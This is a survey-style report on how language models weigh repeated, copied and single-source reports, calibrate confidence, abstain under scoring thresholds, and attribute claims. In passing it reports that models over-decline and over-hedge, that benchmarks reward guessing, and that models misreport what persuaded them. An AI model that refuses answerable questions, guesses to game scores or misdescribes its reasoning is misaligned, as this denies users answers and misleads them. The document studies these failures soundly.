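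Information about rarity helps to identify which answers to doubt. Using token probabilities alone, the researchers correctly sorted 77% of answers into right and wrong. Adding Wikipedia's measures of popularity raised this to 84%, while adding the models' own estimates of popularity instead raised it only to 79%. Asking a model how obscure the painter is could therefore help a little in judging its answer, but less than counting the documents that mention him.

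## How models weigh single and repeated reports in a prompt

A model with the museum's page in its prompt can read the painter's date of birth instead of remembering it. But it still has to decide how much to believe the page, and whether another page with the same date should make it more confident. Several experiments published in 2026 tested such decisions by controlling which reports a model saw.

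### One report

Metales and colleagues asked four models to act as careful fact-checkers and answer "True" or "False" to claims about invented people, such as that someone called Ta Tasken was born in Lima. Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the false claims. When the researchers added a single one-sentence report under the name of an invented newspaper, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the false claims, phi4 21%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 93%.

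A model can accept most of these claims without being gullible. The claims were false only because the researchers had decided so, and nothing in the prompt indicated this. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. A newspaper could print many different wrong birthplaces, so, as in Laplace's lottery, a reader's credence in the one it prints should be close to its general accuracy on birthplaces. A reader who puts that accuracy at 90% should answer "True" every time, as Flash nearly did. By this standard Llama 3.2 accepted far too few of the claims, unless there was reason to think that most claims sent to fact-checkers are wrong.

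The choice between "True" and "False" also hides how confident a model is, since credences of 51% and 99% both lead to "True". A further test allowed "Unsure" as a third answer. Gemini Pro then accepted only 11% of the false claims, while phi4 accepted 33%, which is more than before. Both models answered "Unsure" to all the other claims, so their earlier "False" answers must mostly have expressed doubt rather than disbelief.

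The effect of a report should also depend on how likely the claim was beforehand. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much weight models give to their own prior view. They first recorded the probabilities that a model gave to different answers to a problem, such as 4 × 28 + 15. They then showed it a message that proposed an answer, such as a calculator's output of 137 (the correct answer is 127), and recorded the probabilities again. Their results fit a modified form of Bayes's rule:

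posterior odds = (prior odds)^w × strength of the evidence

On arithmetic problems, all nine models gave their prior view too little weight, with a w between 0.20 and 0.65, compared with 1 for a Bayesian. They gave it even less weight when the proposed answer came from a tool than when the same answer came from a user.

Underweighting the prior distorts a model's credence most when a claim is surprising. A w of 0.5 means taking the square root of the prior odds, so the odds of the politician's death would go from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 100. Suppose that the website falsely reports this death on one day in 1,000, so that its report has a likelihood ratio of 900. The right credence is 8%, but a model with a w of 0.5 would reach 90%. Its credence in the painter's date would be unaffected, because every day in the forty-year span was equally likely at the start, and taking the square root of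 equal probabilities leaves them equal.

This calculation assumes that a result from arithmetic carries over to news, which Kawada and Kellis didn't test. Background knowledge did make the models less likely to accept false claims in Metales and colleagues' experiment. When three newspapers contradicted a fact that the models had already learned, phi4 and the two Gemini models accepted the false claim in 16% to 31% of cases, compared with 76% to 100% for false claims about invented people. However, they also accepted only 11% to 39% of claims that the researchers had designed as genuine changes to known facts. A politician's death today would be a change of this kind.

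### Copies of one report

Metales and colleagues also varied the number of reports, their wording and the information in the prompt about their origin. The table lists the share of false claims about invented people that each model accepted.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical, from three newspapers | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
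| Ten identical, from ten newspapers | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three identical, from one newspaper | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical, with a note that they share a source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three identical, with a table of their sources | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted a claim far more often when the prompt contained three identical reports of it than when it contained one. Gemini Pro's acceptance rate rose less, and the rise could be due to chance. Flash's rate was already near the maximum. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies carried the same newspaper's name, so it was responding to the number of newspapers rather than the number of sentences.

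Some increase may be reasonable, because three newspapers could independently write a sentence as short as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima". That reason no longer applied once the note stated that all the reports were reprints of one wire story, so each model should have returned to the answer it gave with one report. Llama 3.2 and phi4 hardly changed their answers.

Gemini Pro made the opposite mistake. Its acceptance rate should have returned to 64%, but it rejected every claim, including the true ones. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story itself. The mistake looks smaller when "Unsure" was an option, because the model chose it for every claim with the note and had already chosen it for 89% of claims with a single report.

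A note can also mislead a model. When the researchers described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. Someone could try adding such a note to discredit a true story. Falsely describing identical copies as independent didn't significantly raise any model's acceptance.

These results come from small or older models. Llama 3.2 has 3 billion parameters and phi4 has 14 billion, and the researchers ran compressed versions of both. The two Gemini models date from 2025. Each figure is also based on 80 claims, and a one-sentence report gives a model much less to go on than a real article would.

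Almost a fifth of the sampled real news articles had near-duplicates. Metales and colleagues classified 150 of the matched pairs to see why they matched. In 52 pairs, both outlets carried the same news-agency story, and in 40 the outlets had the same owner. Another 22 pairs came from other syndicated material and 8 from press releases. Most of the rest were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

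Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested repetition with longer passages from real websites. The dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. Naphade gave four models passages that all opposed their initial answer. All four changed their answer more often when the passages were paraphrases of a single passage (70% to 77% of cases, depending on the model) than when they were different passages (63% to 68%).

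This seems backwards, because different passages can contribute different evidence. But among the answers that changed, changing one took about two paraphrases on average, compared with about one and a half different passages. A paraphrase written by a model may also be easier to follow than a paragraph from a web page. The experiment is therefore good evidence that repetition persuades models, but weaker evidence that it persuades them more than variety does. The models, which included Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are again old by current standards.

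According to Metales and colleagues, Schuster, Gautam and Markert found in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) that models prefer institutional sources, but that repeating information from a less credible source can reverse this preference. This would help someone who plants many pages for chatbots to find.

People make similar mistakes. Economists use the term *correlation neglect* for the tendency to treat related reports as independent, which Enke and Zimmermann demonstrated experimentally in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), the psychologists Yousif, Aboody and Keil found that people often fail to distinguish a true consensus from a false one, in which several reports rest on the same source. The tests of people and models differ too much to show which do worse.

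### Recognising a shared origin without using it

A model might count copies as separate evidence because it doesn't notice that they share an origin, or because it notices but doesn't take this into account. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations using medical papers. One clinical trial often leads to several papers, such as a main report and a later analysis of the same patients. STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, produced both, while a separate trial, ARISE, tested the same drug on other patients.

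The researchers first showed GPT-5.5 the main STRIVE report and two further papers, and asked which one came from an independent study. It answered correctly all ten times, and did equally well on two other drug topics. In separate conversations, they gave it the main report and the later paper from the same trial, and asked it to judge the medical claim. The answer form had a field for independent corroboration, and GPT-5.5 marked the later paper as such all five times on each topic.

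The model correctly identified that nothing had changed in all 45 attempts where the added paper was an exact repeat or there was no new paper, so it wasn't simply counting documents. It made the mistake only when the second paper had new text and new results, which is also when people are most likely to make it. The later analysis adds some information, such as detail about certain patients, but it can't reveal a fault in how the doctors ran the trial.

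On two further topics, GPT-5.5 wrongly marked the same-trial paper as independent four times out of five, but never did so when instructed to combine papers by trial. With that instruction, it still gave credit to papers from separate trials. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, kept making the mistake every time, even with the instruction.

Only five topics tested the problem in isolation, and asking the same question five times doesn't make up for that. The main measure was also a yes-or-no field on a form, and GPT-5.5 might mark a claim as independently corroborated without becoming much more confident in it.

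Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found a similar gap across a wider range of models. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which two sources disagree, for example about where something is. One source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four. They asked models which source had the better record. In a separate conversation, they asked which answer the model would choose, and tested whether the choice changed when the sources swapped records.

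Many models identified the better record almost every time but differed greatly in how much it affected their choices. Swapping the sources' records changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points, so it always sided with the source with the better record. The change was 33 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for GPT-5.4 and zero for Qwen3.8-27B, even though Qwen3.8-27B had identified the better record 99.5% of the time.

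These choices have no correct answer, because the scenarios don't establish which source is right this time. A large change therefore shows that a model uses the record, but not that it reaches the truth more often. Still, a reader who sees no other relevant difference between the sources should pick the one with the better record, even if its advantage is small, so ignoring the record is hard to justify.

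The scenarios also included three changes to the reports. The same speaker repeated a report, a second speaker passed on the same original observation, or a second speaker's report came from a separate observation, which gave the claim a second evidence root. The table shows the effect of each change on the models' choices in percentage points, with a minus sign where the choices moved in the opposite direction.

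| Model | Same speaker repeats the report | Second speaker, same observation | Second speaker, separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23 | −1 | 42 |
| Grok 4.3 | −3 | 7 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7 | 8 | 20 |

All five models responded most strongly to a separate observation in this test. This is encouraging, but the prompts described where each report came from, so the models didn't have to work that out. Repetition alone still noticeably swayed Claude Opus 4.7. In another set of scenarios, where the sources' records also varied, GPT-6 Sol's response to separate observations was less than 1 point. It followed the source with the better record so consistently that other evidence could barely affect its choice.

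Clearer prompts can make models use what they recognise. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1 to 26 points in one 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 5 to 14 in another. Organising the same facts into a table made little further difference, but adding a general rule about how to weigh evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model hardly changed its use of records, although the rule made it respond more to whether reports had separate origins. The researchers tried these changes only on Qwen models.

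Models can also fail to use what they recognize in tasks that don't involve judging sources. Kawada and Kellis asked models to check proposed answers to logic problems. Models that had correctly rejected an answer still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when they saw it proposed in a message while solving the problem. People can do this too, like the participants who preferred to hear from an independent fire investigator but gave that investigator's report no extra weight.

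When asked what persuaded it, a model may answer incorrectly. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which passage in its prompt had most affected its answer, then checked by removing the passages one at a time. The model had named the right passage for only 26% of questions.

### Calculating with a known degree of dependence

The strongest current evidence in models' favour comes from Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. They gave models a problem with an exact answer. A hidden number is either 0 or 1, and two independent sources each make three reports about it. Each report is right 65% of the time. They varied the correlation between reports from the same source, meaning how strongly those reports tend to be right or wrong together. At a correlation of 0 the reports are independent, and at 1 they always agree, so the second and third add nothing.

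At a correlation of 0.3, the second agreeing report adds about half as much evidence as an independent report would, and the third adds less than a fifth as much. The prompt gave the models every number they needed for the calculation, including the correlation and the prior probability.

Out of 2,976 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the correct probability in 2,974 and GPT-6.1 Sol in 2,975. Two weaker models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, did much worse. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth, and how many each weaker model in effect counted them as. The last column gives the correct credence when all six reports agree and the prior is 50%.

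| Correlation within a source | Correct worth | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Correct credence if all six agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 0.79 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 0.67 | 89% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 0.78 | 83% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 0.12 | 78% |

Haiku counted three fully dependent reports almost as if they were three independent ones, although the prompt gave the correlation. Luna instead repeated the prior probability in about half of its answers, as if there were no reports. Two older open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, treated three fully dependent reports as worth 3.4 and 5.5 independent ones, respectively.

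Shao and colleagues then tested the common remedy of telling the model to count each source once. Their instruction was to use only the earliest report from each source. This made the best models worse when a source's reports were independent. If six independent reports agree, the right credence is 98%, but a model that keeps only two of them will reach 78%. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly, and their average squared error rose from almost zero to 0.044, a typical error of about 21 percentage points. When the reports were fully dependent, the instruction made no difference to either model, because both had already been right.

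The instruction raised Haiku's average squared error from 0.014 to 0.043 when the reports were independent. When they were fully dependent, the error fell from 0.031 to 0.001, because the instruction stopped Haiku from counting the same information three times. Luna rarely followed the instruction but still improved slightly when the reports were independent, because the instruction seemed to make it repeat the prior less often.

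A gentler note told the models that copies add no information, that different reports from one source can still add some, and that they should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. This note hardly hurt any of the four models at any level of correlation, but when the reports were fully dependent, it corrected Haiku much less than the count-once instruction did.

The count-once instruction would also be a mistake if the museum and the local history society had each read the parish register themselves, because the model would ignore the society's page, which is evidence that the museum didn't misread the entry.

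Differences in reasoning may explain part of the gap between the models. Opus and Sol could reason briefly before answering, but the researchers had turned this off for Haiku and Luna. Haiku could still write out some working in its reply. When the researchers told it in a later version of the prompt to give only the answer, its nearly exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

Calculating with a known correlation is easier than working out how two web pages are related. In another version, Shao and colleagues described the dependence in words instead of numbers. Opus came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in only 319 of 998 cases, and Sol in 435. Without the numbers, they could hardly have done so more often, but they still gave less weight to a source's additional reports when the description suggested stronger dependence.

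The good results for Opus and Sol are therefore compatible with the poor ones in the experiments with copied news and medical papers. The best current models can allow for dependence between sources when it is given in numbers in the prompt. GPT-5.5's mistakes with medical papers suggest that a capable model may fail to do so when nobody asks it to, but GPT-5.5 is an earlier model and the test covered few topics. Nobody has yet tested Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol on the medical papers or the copied news reports, so it isn't clear how much of the problem remains.

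### Removing copies before the model reads them

If a model can't be relied on to discount copies, software can remove them first. Metales and colleagues tested this on a simulated news stream. One of the four models from their earlier experiment acted as a judge, and a small model kept learning from the claims the judge approved. Each copied false claim appeared in one original report and ten copies. True claims came from one, two or three independent sources. A detector grouped reports that looked like copies into *chains*, and the judge saw only the earliest report from each chain.

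| Judge | False claims accepted, all reports shown | False claims accepted, one per chain | True claims accepted, all reports shown | True claims accepted, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

When the prompt included all the reports, Llama 3.2 accepted twice as many of the false claims as of the true ones, because the false claims had more copies. Removing the copies reduced acceptance of false claims by 10 to 24 percentage points across the four judges, and acceptance of true claims by at most about 4 points. It helped Flash least, because Flash already accepted claims backed by a single report.

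Many false claims still got through, partly because the detector missed 8% of copies. With ten copies, there is a 57% chance that it will miss at least one (1 − 0.92^10), and a missed copy looks like a second source. The attacker can raise that chance by making more copies.

The method worked better when the researchers inserted the claims into real news articles. The share of copied false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57% to 9%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.2, the share fell from 56% to 7%, but acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points, because repetition had also been leading the model to accept true claims. The results for exact copies somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had used the same detector to find the chains of copied articles.

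A detector that looks for similar text recognised none of the articles that three language models had reworded. The researchers therefore added a test of whether an article contains new names, numbers or quotations, reasoning that independent reporting usually turns up something new. With this test, phi4 accepted 14% of reworded false claims instead of 67%. The figure rose to 34% when the rewriter invented extra details to make the article look independent.

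The test wrongly grouped only one of 100 pairs of independent articles. But when human journalists, who usually add facts of their own, had based two articles on the same source, such as a press release, it detected the connection in only 17% of 63 pairs. It also couldn't detect when two outlets had agreed to publish the same falsehood without copying each other. This problem is similar to the one in Bara's proof that a system can't always tell copied reports from independent ones by reading them.

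Grouping mistakes can also make a model give good evidence too little weight. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave six publicly available models the same evidence but changed how it was grouped. Wrongly splitting one group into several increased its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points, and wrongly merging separate groups reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points. A tool that merges too readily could therefore make two independent records of the painter's birth look like one.

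Metales and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with simple rules. A rule that accepted any claim with three reports accepted every copied false claim but only a quarter of the true ones. A rule that required two separate chains accepted 57% of the copied false claims and half of the true ones. When the researchers increased the share of true claims with a single source to 80%, the two-chain rule accepted only 22% of true claims and still accepted more than 40% of the copied false ones. Under the same conditions, removing copies before phi4 judged the claims lowered the share of true claims it accepted by less than 3 percentage points, because phi4 could still accept a claim with only one report.

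## When a model should assert, attribute or decline

A model with the museum's page in its prompt should be about 95% confident in the painter's date of birth, and a model answering from memory should be about 67% confident. What the model should tell someone who asks also depends on how they will use the date. A pub quiz team would want the date in both cases, but a mason about to carve it on a gravestone might not want it in either case.

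### A threshold for answering

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that links credence to the decision to answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's credence in its answer is c, the expected score for answering is:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c − t. Answering therefore beats declining only when c is greater than t.

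A wrong answer loses 1 point if t is 0.5 and 9 points if t is 0.9. The table gives the expected score for answering, using credences from earlier examples.

| Threshold (t) | Cost of a wrong answer | Birth date, page in prompt (95%) | Birth date, from memory (66.5%) | Politician's death, one report (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.50 | −2.35 | 0 |
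| 0.99 | 99 | −4.00 | −32.5 | −9.00 |

The threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be, so it can differ between two people who ask the same question. If carving the wrong date on a gravestone is 99 times as bad as carving the right one is good, the mason needs to be more than 99% sure of the date, and the museum's page alone isn't enough.

A model with a search tool can also look for better evidence before it decides. At a threshold of 0.9, a model that relies on memory alone for the date should decline and score 0. If a search is sure to find the museum's page, the expected score rises to 0.50, so the model should search unless the penalty for searching is more than half a point.

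### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give no points for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". This amounts to a threshold of 0, at which any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Suppose a test includes questions about 10,000 people's birthdays, and a model has no information about any of them. If it guesses at random, it will get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, and it will outrank an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know". With a threshold of 0.5, each wrong answer would lose a point, and the same guesses would score about −9,946.

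Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason why models still state falsehoods after developers tried to train them not to. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its scale may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false statements. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same problem in four other well-known tests. It adds that the incentive to guess is clearest for multiple-choice questions, where a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. On open questions, guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

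Kalai and colleagues propose writing the threshold into the instructions of the tests that developers already compete on. They think extra tests for hallucination would achieve little while the main rankings still rewarded guessing. Stating the threshold also lets examiners check whether a model becomes more cautious as the threshold rises. Some human exams have long penalised wrong answers, including entrance exams in India and earlier versions of the American SAT.

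In a summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The incentive to guess works through developers, who may train models on similar questions or use scores to choose which version to release. That incentive can't be decisive, because leading models that face much the same tests differ widely in how often they guess.

Another objection is that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are too few categories, and Kalai and colleagues themselves call the scheme a "false trichotomy". It scores a birth date that is off by a day the same as one that is off by a century. It also has no separate score for a less specific answer such as "in the spring of 1848", which may be much more likely to be right than any single day and would satisfy many people who ask.

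### Do models follow a stated threshold?

The remedy also depends on models being able to apply a threshold, t, when given one. A later version of the proposal, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives t points for declining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which leads to the same decisions as the earlier one. Four leading models declined more often as the threshold rose. But *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that declined every question would have.

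Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and found that how often they declined to answer depended far more on the prompt's wording than on the threshold for answering. With a threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered that share by 0.8 percentage points, though a higher threshold should have raised it.

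Without the extra line, one version's decisions on up to 40% of the questions were also inconsistent with any fixed credence. For example, it declined some questions at a low threshold but answered them at a higher one.

To test whether the models failed because they didn't know how likely they were to be right, Moon gave them a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.037. So even an accurate credence would not have been enough, because the models hardly used the probability they were given.

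Separate software can apply the threshold instead, by comparing a corrected measure of the model's confidence with t. This helped at a threshold of 0.5 when Moon fitted the correction to the test questions. When Moon fitted it to one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, this method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than offering the model "I abstain" as a reply. The leading models did respond to the threshold, so model size may partly explain these failures. But a model that often declines may only be responding to an invitation to decline, rather than weighing its evidence.

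### Attribution as a third option

A model can also attribute the claim to its source, as in "The museum's website gives 14 March 1848 as the date of birth." If the page is in the prompt, the model can be almost certain of this sentence even though its credence in the date is only 95%.

Attribution helps much less when a model answers from memory. The model has a 70% chance of recalling the page correctly, so it is about 70% confident that the museum gives this date, barely more confident than it is in the date itself. If it has misremembered, it will attribute an invented date to a real museum, which may mislead people more than an unattributed guess would. A model that can't look up the page could say that it recalls the date but can't confirm where it comes from.

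An accurate attribution lets people with different needs use the same answer. The quiz team can write the date down, while the mason can contact the museum. Someone who knows that the museum confuses namesakes can trust the date less. If the museum later withdraws its page, anyone who kept the attribution will know what to revise.

An attribution can also show how many independent sources a claim has, if the model has traced them. "Ten websites report the death, all citing the same site" accurately describes a single-source claim. A list of ten links would wrongly suggest that the claim has several independent sources, even if every link were genuine. "According to the museum, which cites the parish register" is better still, because it names the original source as well as the report.

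People may remember a claim but forget where it came from. In an experiment published in 1951, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trustworthy sources changed more opinions at first, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later. Later work found that reminding people of the source could restore the difference, which suggests they had stopped connecting the source with the claim.

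How serious this is depends on what the model would otherwise have done. If it would have stated the painter's date flatly, adding the museum's name does no harm even if most people forget it. The politician's death is different, because a cautious model might otherwise have said nothing. Suppose the website's false-report rate is one day in 1,000, so the credence that he died is 8%. If 1,000 people read "A website reports that he died today" and half forget the first four words, 500 people will probably believe something false.

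The second worry is that attribution lets a model spread rumours without taking responsibility for them. "A website reports that the minister took bribes" can be true even if the minister is innocent. English libel law generally treats people who repeat an accusation as if they had made it themselves, because attributing it to someone else does little to protect the person accused.

A model should give its own assessment of a claim along with the source. Suppose one website reports that a politician has died, and six hours later no other outlet has reported it. If someone asks about the death, a good reply would be that only one website has reported it and that the report is probably false. This is more useful than refusing to discuss it, since the person has evidently heard the rumour. Raising it with someone who hadn't asked would be much harder to justify. The threshold for asserting something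 should therefore apply to what a listener is likely to conclude, as well as to the literal sentence.

Different readers take a word such as "probably" to mean different probabilities. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore represent each hedging phrase by a range of probabilities instead of a single number. They listed phrases with the confidence each conveys, then used the list to rewrite models' answers so that the wording better matched how often the answers were right. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on the kinds of question used to fit the method. However, language models supplied the confidence ratings, so the result is weaker evidence about how people would read the answers.

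### When the source disappears

A model that leaves out its source can also mislead people who never used it. In February 2009, just before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economics minister, an anonymous prankster added "Wilhelm" to the long list of first names in his German Wikipedia entry. News outlets including Bild and Spiegel Online copied the name. When Wikipedia's editors asked for a source, someone cited Spiegel Online as evidence. The prankster later described the episode on BILDblog, a site that tracks German press errors.

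This is called *circular citation*. The name looked better supported after the newspapers printed it, but all the reports came from one invented edit. If Spiegel Online had credited Wikipedia for the name, the editors could have seen at once that they couldn't use the article to confirm it.

A language model can do what Spiegel Online did. Suppose it reads the museum's page and answers, "The painter was born on 14 March 1848." Someone copies the sentence to a genealogy website, and a second model later finds both pages. If the year is not in dispute and the second model treats the genealogy page as an independent source that is also right 95% of the time, its credence in the date will rise from 95% to above 99.999%. That credence implies about one mistake in 100,000 such dates, when there would really be about 5,000. The first model could have prevented this by adding "according to the museum's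 website", provided the genealogy page kept those words.

The claim can also return to the model that first made it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. The models, which had been trained on examples with the correct probabilities, read invented reports about a yes-or-no question. Links showed which reports passed on an earlier observation and which contained a new one.

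The researchers then added eight reports that only relayed existing evidence, each quoting the model's own previous confidence. The correct probability stayed the same, but the models' odds rose or fell by a factor of about 3 on average, enough to move a credence from 50% to 75%.

The researchers also trained a second version of each model from the same starting point, using a different method. It taught the models to give the same answer whenever the underlying evidence was the same, and to change it by the right amount when a new observation arrived. After eight relays, these versions' answers changed by an average factor of only about 1.1. They still responded to new observations. When the researchers compared a copied report with a new observation that had the same author and result, the second versions' answers differed by 78% and 77% of the correct amount, compared with 3% and 7% for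 the first versions.

Huang and colleagues also simulated a person who repeats a model's claims more often when the model is more confident. In each of three rounds, the model received its own report again, along with one to three repetitions by the simulated person. The resulting drift was smaller in the versions trained with the second method. However, no real people took part, and the links between reports were always present and correct. The second method taught the models to use such links but not to find missing ones, so it would help little with a genealogy page that doesn't mention the museum.

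### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, advises them to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when the stakes are high. It ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

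The ranking has no numbers, so it doesn't set a threshold, but adding some shows how hedging changes the rule. Suppose the five outcomes score 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −3. A hedged answer then beats no answer when the credence is above 56%, and a confident answer beats a hedged one above 91%. With these scores, a model should hedge the date it remembers and state the date on the page in front of it. It should also hedge the report of the politician's death, because 90% is just below the threshold for a confident answer. If it couldn't hedge, it should answer flatly above 75% and otherwise decline, so hedging lets it answer more questions while asserting fewer things outright.

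OpenAI prefers models to express uncertainty in everyday phrases rather than percentages unless someone asks for numbers. When the source of the uncertainty matters, it suggests phrases such as "If my sources are correct". Its list of reasons for uncertainty includes outdated information and gaps in the model's knowledge, but not a claim's dependence on a single source.

The closest example concerns why one company wants to buy another. The approved answer begins "There are reports suggesting" and adds that neither company has confirmed them. This attribution is vague because "reports" could mean several independent investigations or copies of one rumour. "One newspaper has reported" would be more precise and no longer.

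OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the changes clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises and add a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes don't mention a rule for single-source claims. The guidance on unsupported premises is still relevant, because a user who asks how the politician died assumes that the death happened.

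Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude. When Anthropic announced the constitution, it said the document discusses the high standards of honesty the company wants Claude to hold. Honesty alone doesn't settle how to treat a single-source claim, because a model that counts ten copies of one source as ten sources could be honest and still far too confident.

### The cost of too much hedging

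If a model hedges every answer, its hedges don't help users decide which answers to check. Suppose it answers 100 questions, with a 99% chance of being right on each of 90 and a 60% chance on each of the other 10. It should make about five mistakes, four of them among the 10 doubtful answers. If it hedges only those 10, a user who checks them will find about four mistakes. If it hedges all 100, a user who checks 10 at random will probably find none.

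Declining too often also loses right answers. Moon's models answered only about 9% of questions when the prompt named "I abstain" as a reply, but when forced to answer, they got 35% to 61% right, depending on the version. Larger models can be too cautious as well. In an experiment that Moon cites, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%, which would make sense only if it had less than a 10% chance of getting each of those questions right.

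Developers have a commercial reason to cut back on hedging, since users find it tiresome. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce unnecessary caveats. The *Model Spec* also makes it a violation to evade the takeover question by dismissing everything as speculation.

Naming a source usually has fewer drawbacks than hedging, and it gives the reader something to check. But a biography of the painter that repeated "according to the museum" in every sentence would be hard to read. The model could instead say once, at the start, that the details come from the museum's website unless otherwise stated, and hedge only those that deserve less trust than the rest, such as a birthday on 1 January.
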